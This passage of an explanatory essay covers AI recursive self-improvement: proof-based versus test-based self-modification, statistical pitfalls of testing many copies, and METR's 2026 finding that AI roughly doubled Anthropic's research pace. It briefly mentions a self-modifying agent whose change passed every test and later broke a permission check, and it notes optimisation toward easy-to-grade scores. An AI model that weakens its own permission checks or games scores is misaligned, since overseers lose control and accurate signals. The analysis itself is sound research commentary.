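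2. While it works on the task, part of the machine searches systematically for proofs that follow from the axioms.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to some new code now would lead to more expected success than keeping the old code and continuing to search.
4. If it finds one, it switches. Otherwise, its code stays the same.

The comparison in step 3 accounts for the possibility that further searching will find an even better change, so the machine can't accept an improvement that would prevent a greater one. It can replace any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

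Some changes are easy to justify by proof. If new code sorts a list in fewer steps and always gives the same result as the old code, the proof needs only facts about the code and the hardware. But a proof that a language model would improve by training itself on more chemistry textbooks would need axioms about what users will ask and how the training will change billions of weights, and nobody can supply either.

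The machine would also skip any helpful change that has no proof, or whose proof takes too long to find. If most useful changes to a trained network are like this, the machine would be very safe by its own standard but would hardly ever improve.

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaced proof with tests. A test needs no axioms about the world and no explanation of why a change works. But it guarantees much less than a proof, since a change can pass every test and fail later, as a permission check did in one experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

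### Improvement without understanding

The main reply to the neuroscientist's problem is that an AI can experiment on itself in ways she can't. It can copy itself, change the copy, test it and delete the copy if the change did harm. Engineers can adjust settings such as the size of each training step without seeing inside the network. A comparable experiment on people, such as a new way of schooling them, might take 20 years.

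Suppose that only 1 in 100 proposed changes helps, and nobody can tell in advance which. If a system tests *n* independent changes, its chance of finding at least one improvement is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 63% for 100 tests and 99% for 500. A 1% chance of success would be too low for a patient who could have only one operation, but someone who could try a different operation on each of 500 disposable copies would very probably find one that helps.

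Understanding helps much more when several changes have to happen together. If a redesign needs two changes that are each harmful alone and each have a 1% chance of turning up, random trials will find the pair about once in 10,000 attempts. With three such changes, it is once in a million. In Yudkowsky's example, this is why evolution can't reassign a codon but an engineer could.

However, AI systems don't choose changes at random. A language model has been trained on reports of thousands of earlier experiments, and can propose changes that resemble the successful ones. Even if it can explain very little about how its own weights work, it can use the finding that a certain kind of data often improves mathematical ability. This makes each trial more likely to succeed. The model can also propose pairs of changes that people have found to work together.

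Opacity probably makes bold redesigns rarer without doing much to prevent a long series of smaller gains. Hanson similarly pictured progress coming from thousands of small insights, but he expected them to come from a large community over many years, whereas one company can now run thousands of copies of an AI at once.

### When trials are slow or misleading

Trial and error is fastest when each trial takes little time and computing power. A scaffold edit may take minutes to test on a few programming problems. A new training method may need weeks on thousands of expensive chips, so a company can't test 500 ideas with full-sized training runs. Researchers usually try ideas on small models first, but the results don't always carry over to larger ones, as in Wei and colleagues' example of instruction training.

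Other tests are slow because they depend on events outside the computer. A model can run a mathematical check in seconds, but an experiment on living cells takes days, and a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. Simulations can shorten some of these tests if they are accurate enough.

Testing many copies can also make luck look like improvement. Imagine 100 versions of an agent that are all equally good and would each solve half of all possible tasks. If a developer tests each version on a different random set of 100 tasks, their scores will typically vary by about 5 percentage points by chance. The best version will probably score around 62 or 63%, which will look like a gain of about 12 points even though it is no better than the others. Testing each version on 10,000 tasks would reduce the false gain to a little over 1 point, but the developer would have to run 100 times as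 many tests.

Testing helps an AI improve only if the score measures the right thing. A computer can check many of the answers in programming and mathematics, but the choice of a research direction is much harder to score. An AI that improves by trial and error will therefore tend to improve fastest at whatever is easiest to grade.

Even an AI that understood itself perfectly would face some limits. For example, any method of sorting that works by comparing pairs of numbers provably needs at least 45 comparisons in the worst case to sort 16 numbers. Critics of rapid self-improvement suspect that intelligence in general has similar limits, so that each further gain takes much more computation than the last. They may be right, but nobody has proved such a limit for intelligence.

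### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much these limits matter in practice comes from METR, which examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR was not paid, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

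They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the company seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

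The main public measurement, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

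METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration. Its researchers guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. If METR is right, nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was merely catching up on reinforcement learning may explain part of the early acceleration, but not most of what continued.

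Outsiders can't check that judgement properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

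In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some reason to trust its summary of evidence it couldn't publish, although the summary is no substitute for the evidence.

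### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, doubling total progress from two units to four requires three units from better methods, so researchers have to improve methods three times as fast. If better methods used to contribute two-thirds of the progress, researchers would have to improve them 2.5 times as fast.

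Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and their experiments matter about equally:

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Without extra computing power for experiments, researchers need nine times as much labour to find new methods at three times the rate. Cotra estimates that they would initially have needed four to nine times as much, a range that reflects uncertainty about the required speed-up. Because researchers find the easiest improvements first, keeping up the faster pace would by now take even more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated the multiple at about twelve.

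The agreement is encouraging, but neither figure is very secure. The square root comes from an assumption about how labour and experiments combine, and a different assumption could change the answer a lot. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

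Still, the assessment is strong evidence that opaque systems can speed up their own development. Anthropic's researchers can't fully explain the models they use, and experiments give no reason to think that the models can explain their own workings. But if METR's guess about the cause is even roughly right, these models have done much of the work of improving their successors.

AI systems haven't done this alone. People still connect the trials, decide which results to trust and choose what to train. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers had seen signs that it might soon. METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear specifications, where trial and error works best, and may not apply to messier ones.

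A doubled rate means two years of progress in one, which is a great deal, but that progress came through a series of models rather than in a sudden jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress took a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the pattern look more like a sustained acceleration.

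The acceleration could still compound. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop it from increasing over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But she also reasons that good ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the present pace. One doubling of the pace shows that the AI's contribution in the equation for self-improvement has become large, but it doesn't show which effect is stronger, so *a* could still be above or below 1.
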